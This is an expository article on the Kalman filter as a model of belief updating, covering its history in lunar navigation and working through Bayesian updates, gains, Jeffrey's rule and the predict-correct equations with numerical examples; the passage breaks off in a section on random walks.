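# The Kalman filter as a model of rational belief updating

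## Estimating a quantity that cannot be observed directly

The Kalman filter is a mathematical method for estimating a quantity that changes over time from a series of imperfect measurements. The Hungarian-born engineer Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960. Navigation systems in aircraft, ships and spacecraft rely on it, as do radar tracking and some economic forecasting. The filter keeps a best guess and a figure for how uncertain that guess is. It uses a model of the quantity's behavior to predict what should happen next, and when a measurement comes in, it moves the guess part of the way towards that measurement. A careful person treats news in a similar way, which is why psychologists, economists and philosophers have borrowed the filter as a model of how beliefs change, or of how they should.

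One of the filter's first applications was navigation to the Moon. Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962), in *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position*, worked out how a crew could find its own position without help from the ground. Three numbers for position and three for velocity determine the path of a coasting spacecraft. These six numbers are the *state*, the hidden quantity that the belief is about. The crew measures none of them directly, only three angles: the apparent width of the Earth and two that give its direction. Each sighting is an *observation*, a measurement that depends on the state and contains some error. The angles depend on the craft's position but not its velocity, so the crew can learn its velocity only by combining sightings with the equations of motion.

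Small errors grow large on such a flight. In the team's computer simulation, the craft began its coast about 1.4 km off its planned position and about 2 m/s off its planned velocity. Without correction, those errors would have put it 4,528 km from its planned position at closest approach to the Moon. The simulated crew took 20 sightings, six minutes apart, and the team repeated the exercise with typical angle errors of 5, 20, 50 and 200 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). The estimated miss distance rose gradually towards the true figure, more slowly when the instruments were less accurate.

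The estimator, whether a navigator or a computer, has to project the current guess forward to the time of the next sighting, calculate the angles the instruments should show if the guess is right, and compare those with the angles they do show. Some of the disagreement comes from error in the guess and some from error in the instrument. To divide it between them, the estimator has to keep track of how good the guess is in each direction. The simulated crew knew least about its distance from the Earth, because that figure came mainly from the Earth's apparent width, which turned out to be a poor source.

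### Random error, mean and variance

Suppose an instrument measures a distance of 100 km five times and gives readings of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 km. The scatter is *random error*, which varies unpredictably between readings and averages to zero over many of them. An instrument that always read 3 km too long would have a bias, which averaging would not remove. The *mean* is the average of the readings, here 100 km. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the squared distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is 2 square kilometers. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is about 1.4 km and gives the typical size of an error in the original units.

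A mean and a variance can also describe a belief. Before the first sighting, the mean m for each of the craft's position coordinates was its planned value, which was the best guess available. The standard deviation was 1 km, so the variance P was 1 square kilometer. Because the craft is in only one place, P measures the navigator's uncertainty about where it is, rather than scatter in its position.

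A mean and a variance do not fully describe every belief, but they do fully describe one that has the shape of a *normal* or *Gaussian* distribution, the bell curve. About 68% of the probability then lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The chance that a given coordinate of the spacecraft is within 1 km of plan is therefore roughly two in three. The team drew its six starting errors at random from a normal distribution, and two exceeded one standard deviation, about as many as expected.

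### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The belief before an observation is the *prior* and the belief after it is the *posterior*. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the craft can be in only two places, and the navigator's prior is 80% that it is on its planned path and 20% that it is 2 km off it. An instrument whose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 km, then reads 2 km off the path.

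The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. A normal curve is about 7.4 times as high at its center as it is two standard deviations out, so this reading is 7.4 times as probable if the craft is 2 km off as it is if the craft is on its path. *Bayes' theorem* combines the two ingredients:

P(state | data) ∝ P(data | state) × P(state)

The upright bar means "given", and the sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one. For "2 km off" the product is 7.4 × 0.2 = 1.48, and for "on the path" it is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Scaling gives a posterior of about 65% for "2 km off", up from 20%. The reading favored "2 km off" by more than seven to one, but the final odds are less than two to one because the prior favored "on the path" by four to one.

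The filter does this for every possible position at once. If the prior and the observation error are normal and the observation depends linearly on the state, then the posterior is also normal, and a new m and P describe it fully. The *Kalman gain* is the share of the disagreement by which the mean moves.

Bayes' theorem by itself relates probabilities that someone holds at a single time. Before looking at the instrument, the navigator can work out that the craft is 65% likely to be 2 km off *supposing* that the reading turns out to be 2 km. A further rule, which philosophers call *conditionalization*, requires the navigator to adopt that 65% as the new belief once the reading has come in. Singpurwalla, Polson and Soyer (2017), in *From Least Squares to Signal Processing and Particle Filtering*, point out that this rule is implicit in Kalman filtering and that people use it routinely but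 seldom recognize it. They also say that probabilities given supposed data can differ from probabilities given data actually observed. For example, if a crewmate calls out a reading only when other instruments look wrong as well, the call itself gives the navigator information beyond the number, and 65% is no longer the right answer.

### Keeping a summary and discarding the data

The filter is *recursive*, which means that each new estimate depends only on the last estimate and the latest observation. A running average works the same way. If four readings average 10 and the fifth is 15, the new average is 10 + (15 − 10)/5 = 11, and calculating it doesn't require the individual values of the first four.

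In the filter, the estimate and its variance serve the same purpose as the running average. Ho and Lee (1964), in *A Bayesian Approach to Problems in Stochastic Estimation and Control*, call this pair a *sufficient statistic*, which means that once you have it, the old observations add no information about the present state. For the flight around the Moon, the summary consists of six estimates and 21 figures for their uncertainty. These figures are a variance for each estimate and a *covariance* for each pair of estimates, which measures how their errors vary together. The total stays at 27 numbers however many sightings are made. Other methods of the time generally reprocessed all the observations, which was a heavy load for a small onboard computer.

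Recursion also makes the filter attractive as a model of human belief, because people forget most of their evidence and keep the opinion they formed from it. Under certain conditions, the filter shows, forgetting the evidence does not make the opinion less accurate. The main condition is that the person's model of the world was right to begin with. Someone who later learns that an instrument was faulty may no longer have the readings needed to correct their opinion.

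### From Wiener to the Bayesian reading

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on an earlier version of the problem around 1942, when he was trying to predict where to aim anti-aircraft guns at dodging airplanes. He treated the observations as a signal plus noise and looked for the weighting of past observations that would minimize the average squared error. The work stayed classified until 1949. Wiener assumed that the signal and the noise were *stationary*, meaning that their statistical properties do not change over time, which is a poor assumption for a rocket leaving the Earth's gravity. His approach also led to an integral equation that Singpurwalla and colleagues describe as notoriously hard to solve.

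Kalman's 1960 paper instead described the signal by a rule that takes the state from one moment to the next and adds a random disturbance. This rule lets the estimate be updated step by step, and nothing has to be stationary. The derivation belonged to the tradition of *least squares*, which picks the estimate with the smallest squared error and goes back to the 18-year-old Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1795. Peter Swerling had already used recursive updating in a 1958 memorandum on satellite orbits for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and later claimed priority.

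Stanley Schmidt, a branch head at NASA's Ames Research Center, had been looking since 1959 for a way to navigate to the Moon. Kalman came to Ames to present his work. NASA says Schmidt invited him, but SpaceRef's *Stanley Schmidt Former NASA Ames Aerospace Engineer Dies* (2015) says he came uninvited. Kalman's equations were linear, but a spacecraft's motion is not, so Schmidt's group replaced the nonlinear equations with linear approximations. They recalculated these around the current estimate at each sighting, because that estimate is usually closer to the truth than the flight plan. This method became the *extended Kalman filter*. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) calls the Ames work the first publicly known application of the filter. The lunar module's computer was running a Kalman filter when Apollo 11 landed in 1969.

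The interpretation of the filter as a theory of belief, which none of this work required, came from people who noticed that a Bayesian argument led to the same equations. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was estimating trajectories by Bayesian methods at the time. In their report, Smith and colleagues at Ames concluded that the ideas behind the two approaches were basically the same. Two years later Ho and Lee derived the filter directly from Bayes' rule.

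Statisticians usually credit the Bayesian form of the filter to P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens, who used it for forecasting in papers of 1971 and 1976. In *Understanding the Kalman Filter*, a short 1983 tutorial that made the Bayesian reading widely accessible, Meinhold and Singpurwalla say that Harrison and Stevens were apparently the first to publish it, but Ho and Lee had done so seven years before Harrison and Stevens. Meinhold and Singpurwalla present each cycle of the filter as a prior, a likelihood and a posterior, and remark that the Bayesian route produces a whole probability distribution for the state, where least squares produces a single best estimate. The Bayesian route needs the errors to be normal, while Kalman's needs only their means and variances, as *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (2024) stresses. But a distribution is useful in a model of belief, since a person's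 opinion about a quantity includes how sure that person is.

### Tool, description and norm

Several fields now use the filter in this way. Psychologists apply it to conditioning experiments, in which an animal or a person learns how strongly a signal predicts a reward. The hidden state is the strength of that link. Economists use it to model how firms and forecasters estimate inflation or growth from noisy figures. Philosophers of mind use it as a small worked example of the theory that the brain predicts sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Logicians of belief change study which beliefs a person should give up on learning something new. For them, the filter is a numerical case in which learning about the world and keeping up with changes in it are separate steps.

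People who recommend the filter may mean that it is a good tool, that it describes how people learn, or that it describes how they ought to learn. Reasons to accept one of these claims are often not reasons to accept the others.

Smith and colleagues judged estimates by squared error partly because minimizing it also reduced the fuel wasted on course corrections, and partly because it made the mathematics convenient. They used linear formulas because the onboard computer had to be simple. These are excellent reasons to use the method as a tool for guiding a spacecraft, but they have little bearing on what anyone should believe about inflation.

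Researchers can test whether people learn like a Kalman filter by showing volunteers a series of noisy readings and checking whether their estimates move by the amounts the filter's equations give. Volunteers might match the equations without having heard of Bayes' theorem. They might also follow the equations while assuming that the readings are far more reliable than they are, in which case the filter would describe their learning accurately but their beliefs would be poor.

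The claim that people ought to revise their beliefs as the filter does needs an argument about rationality, usually one based on conditionalization. If a rational person conditionalizes, and models the world as linear with normal errors of known size, then the filter's answer is the only one that person can consistently give. Both conditions are disputable, and the second is often false. A forecaster whose revisions differ from the filter's may therefore be reasoning badly, or may have good grounds for doubting the model.

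## How far one observation should move a belief

A belief is easiest to update when it is about a quantity that does not change. *Kalman Filter for Bayesians*, an online tutorial, uses a temperature as its example. Someone guesses that it is 70 degrees Fahrenheit but is not at all sure, so the prior has mean m = 70 and variance P = 20 (a standard deviation of about 4.5 degrees). An unbiased thermometer, whose random errors have variance R = 5 (a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees), reads z = 78. The new estimate, which Bayes' theorem gives exactly, should lie between 70 and 78, and closer to 78 because the thermometer is more precise than the guess.

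### Multiplying two bell curves

At any temperature x, the height of the prior's bell curve is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2P), where exp means the number e raised to the power in the brackets. The likelihood of x, given the reading z, is proportional to exp(−(z − x)²/2R). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the posterior is proportional to

exp(−½[(x − m)²/P + (x − z)²/R])

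The expression in square brackets is a quadratic in x, which makes the posterior another bell curve. Its mean m′ and variance P′ come from collecting terms. The coefficient of x² is 1/P + 1/R and the coefficient of x is −2(m/P + z/R). In a bell curve with mean m′ and variance P′, the same coefficients are 1/P′ and −2m′/P′. Matching them gives

1/P′ = 1/P + 1/R

m′ = (m/P + z/R) / (1/P + 1/R)

One divided by a variance is a *precision*, so the first line means that precisions add. The second line makes the new mean an average of the old mean and the reading, each weighted by its precision. The guess has a precision of 0.05 and the thermometer has a precision of 0.2. These add up to 0.25, so the new variance is 1/0.25 = 4. The new mean is (0.05 × 70 + 0.2 × 78)/0.25 = 76.4 degrees.

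Engineers usually rearrange these two lines into three, as Faragher does in *Understanding the Basis of the Kalman Filter* (2012) for the position of a train:

K = P/(P + R)

m′ = m + K(z − m)

P′ = (1 − K)P

The difference z − m between the reading and what the person expected is called the *innovation*. Here the innovation is 8 degrees and the Kalman gain K is 20/25 = 0.8, so the estimate rises by 6.4 degrees to 76.4, and the variance falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4. With a perfect thermometer, R would be zero and K would be 1, so the person would adopt the reading. K falls towards zero as the thermometer becomes less reliable and R grows.

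The formula for the new variance does not include the reading z, so a reading of exactly 70 or of 178 would also have cut the variance to 4. The result for 178 is hard to accept, and the section "Surprising evidence" covers it.

The formula for the gain holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, treat the guess and the reading as two noisy estimates with uncorrelated errors and look for the weighted average with the smallest variance. If the reading gets weight w and the guess gets 1 − w, the variance of the average is (1 − w)²P + w²R. An even split gives 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.25, which is worse than the thermometer's variance of 5, but a weight of 0.8 on the reading gives 4, which is better than either source alone. Setting the slope of the expression to zero shows that the best weight is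 always P/(P + R), which is K. Pei and colleagues stress that a poor source still carries some information and is worth discarding only if one has no confidence in it at all.

### Why the order of the readings does not matter

Suppose the thermometer now shows 74. The posterior from the first reading becomes the prior for the second, so m = 76.4 and P = 4. The gain is 4/9, or about 0.444, and the innovation is −2.4 degrees. The estimate falls to 75.33 and the variance to 2.22.

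If the 74 had come first, the estimate would have gone from 70 to 73.2, and the reading of 78 would then have raised it by 0.444 × 4.8, to 75.33. Taking both readings at once gives the same answer. The precisions are 0.05 for the guess and 0.2 for each reading, which makes 0.45 in total, and (0.05 × 70 + 0.2 × 78 + 0.2 × 74)/0.45 = 75.33. The variance is 1/0.45 = 2.22 whether the readings are combined in either order or at once. The results match because each reading adds its precision to one running total and its precision-weighted value to another, and sums do not depend on order. Pei and colleagues prove that, in general, combining estimates one at a time loses nothing compared with combining them all together.

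*Kalman Filter for Bayesians* notes that the prior and the observation can trade places. A person who starts at 70 with a variance of 20 and then gets a reading of 78 with a variance of 5 ends at 76.4 with a variance of 4, and swapping the two gives the same result. The original guess of 70 is treated like a reading from a less precise thermometer. It gets a quarter of the weight of the 78 reading because its variance is four times as large.

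Plausible-looking rules often give different final beliefs when the same evidence arrives in a different order. For example, a person might start at 70 and always move halfway to the latest reading. Readings of 78 and then 74 move the estimate to 74 and leave it there, while the opposite order moves it to 72 and then 75. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, finds that Kalman-style updates in general can depend on order if the gain is set arbitrarily, but that with the optimal gain each source's precision adds to the total, so order doesn't matter.

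Philosophers have used order-independence to choose between rules for combining opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a person who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and then reads an equally competent and well-informed columnist who puts it at 80%. Splitting the difference gives 60%. Multiplying the odds, 2 to 3 by 4 to 1, gives 8 to 3, or about 73%. If another columnist says 20%, splitting the difference each time gives 40% or 55%, depending on which columnist the person read first, while multiplying gives 40% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that multiplication is the only rule meeting four conditions for which the order never matters when the person goes on to adjust related beliefs. The rule must treat the two opinions symmetrically, respond smoothly to small changes, give a higher result when one of the opinions rises, and leave two people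 at 50% where they are. The Kalman filter also multiplies, but it multiplies whole bell curves, and this averages their means.

They accept that order should sometimes matter. In their example, a pundit gives a serious opinion if consulted first, but is so insulted at being consulted second that he adopts wild views. The order then changes the evidence itself. The time of a reading also matters if the quantity has since changed, which the next section covers.

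### Why later evidence moves a belief less

The first reading had a gain of 0.8 and the second, from the same thermometer, had a gain of 0.444. The next gains are 0.31 and 0.24, the tenth is just under 0.1 and the hundredth is 0.01. After n − 1 readings the precision of the belief is 1/P + (n − 1)/R, where P is the variance of the original guess. Putting this into the formula for the gain gives, for the nth reading,

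K = 1/(n + R/P)

In the example R/P is 0.25, so the guess counts as much as a quarter of a reading. As n grows, that fraction matters less and the gain approaches 1/n. With no prior opinion, the gain is exactly 1/n and the filter becomes the running average of the previous section, as *Kalman and Bayes average grades* shows for a student's marks.

Early evidence moves the estimate more than late evidence of the same quality, but both have the same weight in the final estimate. The first reading moved the estimate by 80% of the innovation because there was little else to go on. The second reading then reduced the weight of the first. In the final estimate of 75.33, each reading has a weight of 0.444 and the original guess has the remaining 0.111.

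Suppose two people are looking at the thermometer. One has just arrived with a vague prior of variance 20, and the other started with the same prior but has already taken 20 readings. Both expect 70, and the thermometer shows 75. The newcomer's estimate moves by 4 degrees and the other's by less than a quarter of a degree. Both are following the same rule, even though the second person might look stubborn, and the newcomer would have moved just as little after seeing the same 20 readings.

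A person is stubborn, in a sense worth criticizing, if their gain is lower than their past evidence justifies. Somebody who had seen no readings but began with a variance of 0.25 would respond to a first reading almost exactly as the veteran does to a twenty-first. An observer therefore cannot judge whether a person is stubborn from the size of one revision without also knowing how much evidence lies behind the opinion. The gain shrinks towards zero only if the quantity is fixed. If it drifts, old readings go out of date, and a person who let the gain fall to 0.01 would be making a mistake.

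### Three things called confidence

A person can be confident in a reading, an opinion or an instrument, and Richardson uses the Kalman filter to separate these three kinds of confidence. *Learner's confidence* is how seriously to take an observation when revising a belief, and the gain K measures it. *Internal confidence* is the certainty of the belief itself, which is high when P is low. *Statistical confidence* is the reliability of the source, which is high when R is low.

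With the optimal gain, P and R determine K, so trust in a reading can change even when the instrument's reliability does not. Trust fell from 0.8 to 0.444 between the first and second readings because the person had become more certain of the temperature. The thermometer was exactly as reliable as before, but anyone who confused trust with reliability would conclude that the person had begun to doubt it. Reliability can also change while the prior stays the same. A cheaper thermometer with a variance of 20 would have had a gain of 0.5, and the first reading would have moved the estimate only to 74.

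Two people can trust a reading equally even if they differ in how certain they are and how reliable their thermometers are. A person with P = 4 and R = 1 has a gain of 0.8, and so does a person with P = 20 and R = 5. Both go from 70 to 76.4 on a reading of 78. All their later gains are equal too, because the gain depends only on the ratio of P to R. But after the first reading, the first person has a variance of 0.8 and the second has a variance of 4. A researcher could not tell them apart from their best guesses, however many they made, and would have to ask how sure they are or find some other sign of it.

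Richardson gives another case in which trust and probability differ. An untrustworthy source tells a person something the person already believes. The person considers the statement very probable both before and after hearing it, but hardly trusts the source. For example, suppose that after the two readings, a neighbor whose guesses have a variance of 200 says it is about 75 degrees. The gain for this guess is about 0.01. If someone asks "Are you confident in what your neighbor said?", the answer is yes if the question is about the temperature and no if it is about the neighbor.

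Richardson argues that trust need not follow from the other two quantities, as it has so far. His example is a program that learns to screen job applications from records of past hiring decisions. He argues that a company that wants to discriminate less should give those records little trust, even though they are accurate, because they are a bad guide to how it should hire from now on.

The example is less decisive than it looks. The records accurately show whom past managers chose, but if the hidden quantity is each applicant's suitability, they are evidence with a large and probably biased error. The filter's framework can represent low trust in them through the model of the source. The example still poses a problem if the company is deciding what its practice *should be* rather than estimating a fact. There is then no true value from which the records could err, so P and R have no clear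 meaning. Richardson regards trust that comes entirely from a probabilistic model as an important special case, and leaves open how to set trust in other cases. The special case covers most of what one needs for beliefs about a temperature or an inflation rate, provided that the values of P and R are right.

### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

In the filter, the person knows exactly what the thermometer shows but is unsure how far to trust it. In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered evidence that is itself uncertain. In his standard example, someone glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away 70% sure that it is green and 30% sure that it is blue. There may be no sentence that captures exactly what the person saw, and so nothing definite to conditionalize on.

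*Jeffrey's rule* takes the new probabilities for the color as given and adjusts everything else to fit. Writing Pr for probability, to keep it apart from the variance P, the new probability of any other statement H is

new Pr(H) = Pr(H | green) × 0.7 + Pr(H | blue) × 0.3

After glimpsing a piece of cloth, a person thinks it has a 70% chance of being green and a 30% chance of being blue. If green cloth has a 40% chance of selling tomorrow and blue cloth an 80% chance, the new probability of a sale is (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.52, or 52%. This calculation assumes that the glimpse changed the person's belief about the color but not how likely cloth of a given color is to sell.

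Richardson argues that a person using this rule trusts the input completely, even though the input is a set of probabilities. Many people instead take the rule for a way of learning with less than full confidence. The 70% replaces whatever the person thought about the color before the glimpse. Applying the rule again with the same input changes nothing, just as ordinary conditionalization on a statement changes nothing once a person has fully accepted it.

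Suppose the thermometer gives the message "78, with a variance of 5". The Kalman filter weighs this reading against the prior, whereas Jeffrey's rule takes it as the new belief about the temperature. The table shows the resulting mean, with the variance in brackets, for a person who starts at 70 with a variance of 20. Each message has a variance of 5 and, for the filter, an independent error.

| Messages received | Kalman update | Jeffrey's rule |
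|---|---|---|
| 78 | 76.4 (4) | 78 (5) |
| 78, then 78 again | 77.1 (2.2) | 78 (5) |
| 78, then 74 | 75.3 (2.2) | 74 (5) |
| 74, then 78 | 75.3 (2.2) | 78 (5) |

Under Jeffrey's rule, the last message determines the new belief about the temperature, and the old opinion can't be recovered from that belief and the message. A Kalman update, however, can be undone. If the first thermometer turns out to be broken, a person who remembers its reading can subtract its precision, 0.2, from the total of 0.25. This leaves a precision of 0.05, which is a variance of 20. The same subtraction on the precision-weighted values gives (0.25 × 76.4 − 0.2 × 78)/0.05 = 70, the original guess.

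Jeffrey's rule can still be right, depending on what an uncertain observation means. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) describes an experimenter who times a falling ball to estimate gravitational acceleration and records 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds. This might mean that the true time is normally distributed around 0.5 seconds, in which case Jeffrey's rule applies. Or it might mean that the stopwatch showed 0.5 seconds and that stopwatches make errors of about 0.05 seconds. Munk and colleagues call this second interpretation *virtual evidence*, a term from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it is how the Kalman filter treats its observations. The two interpretations can lead to very different conclusions from the same figures. Munk and colleagues think physicists seldom specify which they mean, and tend to use virtual evidence even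 where Jeffrey's rule would usually be the right choice.

Suppose a colleague began with the same prior as you, a mean of 70 and a variance of 20, then saw a thermometer reading of 80 and now tells you "78, with a variance of 4". That estimate already includes the shared prior, so if you have no other evidence you should adopt it unchanged, as Jeffrey's rule prescribes. If you treat it as a raw reading, you count the prior twice and get 76.7 with a variance of 3.3, which is too close to the original guess and too certain. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) makes a similar distinction, suggesting that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting a belief and Pearl's is for improving one.

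One version of Jeffrey's rule behaves much like the filter. In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that the input should be how strongly an experience favors a statement, rather than the probability the person ends up with. Suppose the glimpse by candlelight favors green by four to one. A person who was at 50% goes to 80%, while one who was at 20% goes only to 50%. With such inputs, the order of two glimpses no longer matters. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that Field's formula has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the strength of the experience in place of the likelihoods. A thermometer's reading and its variance are the same sort of input. They determine how strongly the evidence favors one temperature over another, but the final belief also depends on the prior.

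## The full method: predict, then correct

A thermometer reading taken an hour ago is weaker evidence about the temperature now than about the temperature then, because the weather may have changed. The rule for combining a guess with a reading doesn't account for this, since it treats the quantity as fixed. The full Kalman filter adds a step between readings that carries the belief forward in time. It also handles several related quantities at once.

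### The model and its assumptions

The filter needs a model of how the state changes and of how observations depend on it. Both parts are linear equations:

next state = F × state + process noise

observation = H × state + observation noise

The state is a list of numbers. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the *transition matrix* F holds the weights. The *observation matrix* H turns the state into the reading that an error-free instrument would give. The process noise has variance Q and covers unpredictable changes in the state. The observation noise has variance R, as before. If the state has several numbers, Q is a table of variances and covariances, and so is R if there are several readings.

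Meinhold and Singpurwalla give the example of tracking a satellite, where the state is again a position and a speed. The transition matrix F comes from the laws of orbital motion, and the process noise allows for departures from those laws, such as the effect of the Earth's uneven gravity. (They write G for the transition matrix and F for the observation matrix.) In their other example, a factory counts defective items in samples, and the state is the true defect level and how fast it is drifting.

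Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, a standard textbook, set out the conditions under which the filter gives the exact Bayesian answer:

1. The next state and the observation both depend linearly on the current state, apart from any known constants added to them.
2. The person knows F, H, Q and R. Their values may change from step to step, but the person has to know each one in advance.
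3. Given the present state, the past is no further help in predicting the future. This is the *Markov property*.
4. Given the present state, an observation does not depend on earlier states or earlier observations. An instrument's error today is therefore no clue to its error tomorrow.
5. Both kinds of noise have normal distributions with a mean of zero, and they are independent of each other.
6. The starting belief is also normal, with a definite mean and variance.

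Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they look. The position of a moving car does not have the Markov property, because two earlier positions give its speed, which helps predict the next one. If the state also includes velocity, the earlier positions add nothing to the prediction. Soyer (2016), in *Kalman Filtering and Sequential Bayesian Analysis*, notes that a version of the filter can handle process noise and observation noise that are correlated with each other. Knowing Q and R is harder, and the section "When the noise levels are unknown or misjudged" covers that problem.

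### Carrying the belief forward

Suppose the navigator from the earlier example is 65% sure that the craft is 2 km off its path and 35% sure that it is on the path. Over the next hour, a craft in either place has a 10% chance of moving to the other. The probability that it will be 2 km off in an hour is (0.65 × 0.9) + (0.35 × 0.1) = 0.62. Even without new information, the navigator should be slightly less confident about where the craft will be than about where it is now.

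The calculation considers each place where the craft might be now, multiplies its probability by the chance of moving from there to the new place, and adds up the results. Because of the Markov property, the navigator can do this without looking back at earlier readings. For a state that can take any value, the sum becomes an integral. In a linear model with normal noise, the integral has an exact solution, and the result is another normal distribution with mean m⁻ and variance P⁻:

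m⁻ = F m

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The raised minus sign marks a belief about the new moment, before the new observation. Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns swapped. The first equation applies the law of motion to the best guess. Process noise does not appear in it because noise with a mean of zero gives no reason to shift the guess either way. In the second equation, F P Fᵀ is the old uncertainty after the law of motion has acted on it, and Q is the uncertainty that process noise adds. When the state is a single quantity, F P Fᵀ is F²P.

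Prediction usually makes a belief less certain, but it can make it more certain. Suppose a cup of coffee is cooling, and its excess over room temperature halves every ten minutes. Someone guesses that the excess is 40 degrees, with a variance of 16. F is 0.5, so the prediction for ten minutes later is an excess of 20 degrees, with a variance of 4 plus Q. As long as Q is below 12, the person is more certain of the later temperature than of the present one.

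If no observation arrives, the person can repeat the prediction step for as long as necessary. Forecasts further ahead come from the same repetition.

### Correcting it with an observation

When an observation z arrives, five formulas revise the prediction:

e = z − H m⁻

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

m = m⁻ + K e

P = P⁻ − K S Kᵀ

The innovation e is the surprise, as before, and S is its variance. A reading can differ from the expected one because the belief about the state is wrong, which contributes H P⁻ Hᵀ to S, or because the instrument is wrong, which contributes R. P⁻ Hᵀ is the covariance between each quantity in the state and the innovation. The gain K is that covariance divided by S, or multiplied by the inverse matrix S⁻¹ if there are several readings at once. The last two lines move the estimate and reduce its variance. For a single quantity measured directly, H is 1 and the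 gain becomes P⁻/(P⁻ + R), which is the rule for a fixed temperature with P⁻ in place of P.

Meinhold and Singpurwalla derive these formulas by asking what the person believes just before the reading arrives. At that point both the state and the innovation are uncertain. The innovation equals H × (state − m⁻) plus the observation noise, so the two are related, and together they have a joint normal distribution:

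- The state has mean m⁻ and variance P⁻.
- The innovation has mean 0 and variance H P⁻ Hᵀ + R, which is S.
- The covariance between them is P⁻ Hᵀ.

The person already knows m⁻, so learning z amounts to learning e. The remaining step is to find the distribution of the state given e. Meinhold and Singpurwalla take the formula for this from a standard theorem about normal distributions.

We can justify the theorem by defining the remainder as the state minus (m⁻ + K e). The covariance between the remainder and the innovation is P⁻ Hᵀ − K S, which is zero if K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the innovation then contains no information about the remainder. Once the reading fixes e, the remainder still has mean zero and variance P⁻ − K S Kᵀ. The state therefore has mean m⁻ + K e and the same variance, which are the last two formulas above.

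K is a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that best predicts the state from the innovation. QuantEcon's *A First Look at the Kalman Filter*, an online lecture for economists, also describes the correction as a regression of the state on the innovation. A researcher usually fits a regression slope to many pairs of data, but here there is only one pair and the person never sees the state, so the slope has to come from the model.

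As with the fixed temperature, the reading does not affect the variance or the gain. An engineer could therefore calculate every gain before the first observation and store the list, as Särkkä (2019) points out in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides. For a person, this means that the model and the starting variance determine in advance how far each observation will move the estimate per unit of surprise. The observations determine only the size and direction of the surprises.

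### Evidence about one thing that changes belief about another

Suppose an object is moving along a line. Its starting position and velocity are unknown, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their errors are uncorrelated. Distances are in meters and each step lasts one second. There is no process noise, so the velocity stays constant. The new position is the old position plus the velocity, which makes F = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. The instrument measures only position, so H = [1, 0].

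After one step the predicted means are still 0, and the predicted covariance matrix is

P⁻ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

The position now has a variance of 2, because it combines two unknowns that each have a variance of 1. The velocity still has a variance of 1. The other two entries are the covariance between position and velocity, which has risen from 0 to 1 because an object that is faster than expected will also be further along than expected.

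The instrument then measures a position of 4, with R = 2. The innovation is 4, and its variance S is 2 + 2 = 4. The gains are 2/4 = 0.5 for position and 1/4 = 0.25 for velocity. The estimated position becomes 2 and the estimated velocity 1, although the instrument measured only position. The variance of the position falls from 2 to 1, and the variance of the velocity falls from 1 to 0.75.

The update divides the discrepancy among three possible explanations in proportion to their variances. The object might have started further along than expected, it might be moving faster, or the instrument might have read too high. The variances are 1, 1 and 2, so the update attributes 1 meter of the discrepancy to the starting position, 1 meter to the velocity and 2 meters to instrument error. The new position estimate of 2 meters is the revised starting point of 1 meter plus the 1 meter traveled in one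 second at the revised velocity.

At the start, when the covariance was still 0, a measurement from the same instrument would have provided no information about velocity. The gains would have been 1/3 for position and 0 for velocity. The law of motion creates the link between position and velocity, as it did for the crew of the lunar spacecraft.

For the next second, the filter predicts a position of 3 and a velocity of 1. Suppose the second reading is 2, the same as the estimated position a second earlier. The object should have moved to 3 by now, so the innovation is −1. The position estimate falls from 3 to 2.42 and the velocity estimate from 1 to 0.74. An observer who compared the reading with the old estimate instead of the prediction would see no reason for the person to change their mind.

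A covariance can also be negative. After the first reading, the starting point and the velocity have a covariance of −0.25, because a change in either could explain why the reading differed from the prediction. If a reliable witness then reports that the object started at 2, not 1, the estimated velocity falls from 1 to 0.67, because the starting point now accounts for more of the reading.

Beliefs on other subjects can be linked in the same way. Suppose a shopper thinks that prices at two supermarkets tend to be high or low together. The shopper's estimate of the price level at the first store has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the estimate for the second. A receipt from the first store that raises the estimate there by 4% should then raise the estimate for the second by 2%, because the covariance is half the variance. Without the covariance, the shopper would learn nothing about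 one store from a receipt from the other. But a belief about 100 quantities needs 100 variances and 4,950 covariances, and it is hard to imagine a person keeping track of them all.

Särkkä and Svensson simulate a car that moves in two dimensions under random accelerations. The state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. An instrument measures the position ten times per unit of time, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The raw measurements have a typical error of 0.77, which the filter reduces to 0.43. The process noise has covariances as well as variances, because an unexpected push changes the car's velocity and, through it, the position. In one short step, the pushes add 0.1 to the variance of each velocity but only about 0.0003 to the variance of each position.

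### When the gain stops falling

The simplest changing quantity is a *random walk*, which moves at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance Q. If a person observes it directly, F = 1 and H = 1. The best prediction is that the quantity will stay where it is, but the variance grows from P to P⁻ = P + Q, so the person becomes less certain with each prediction.

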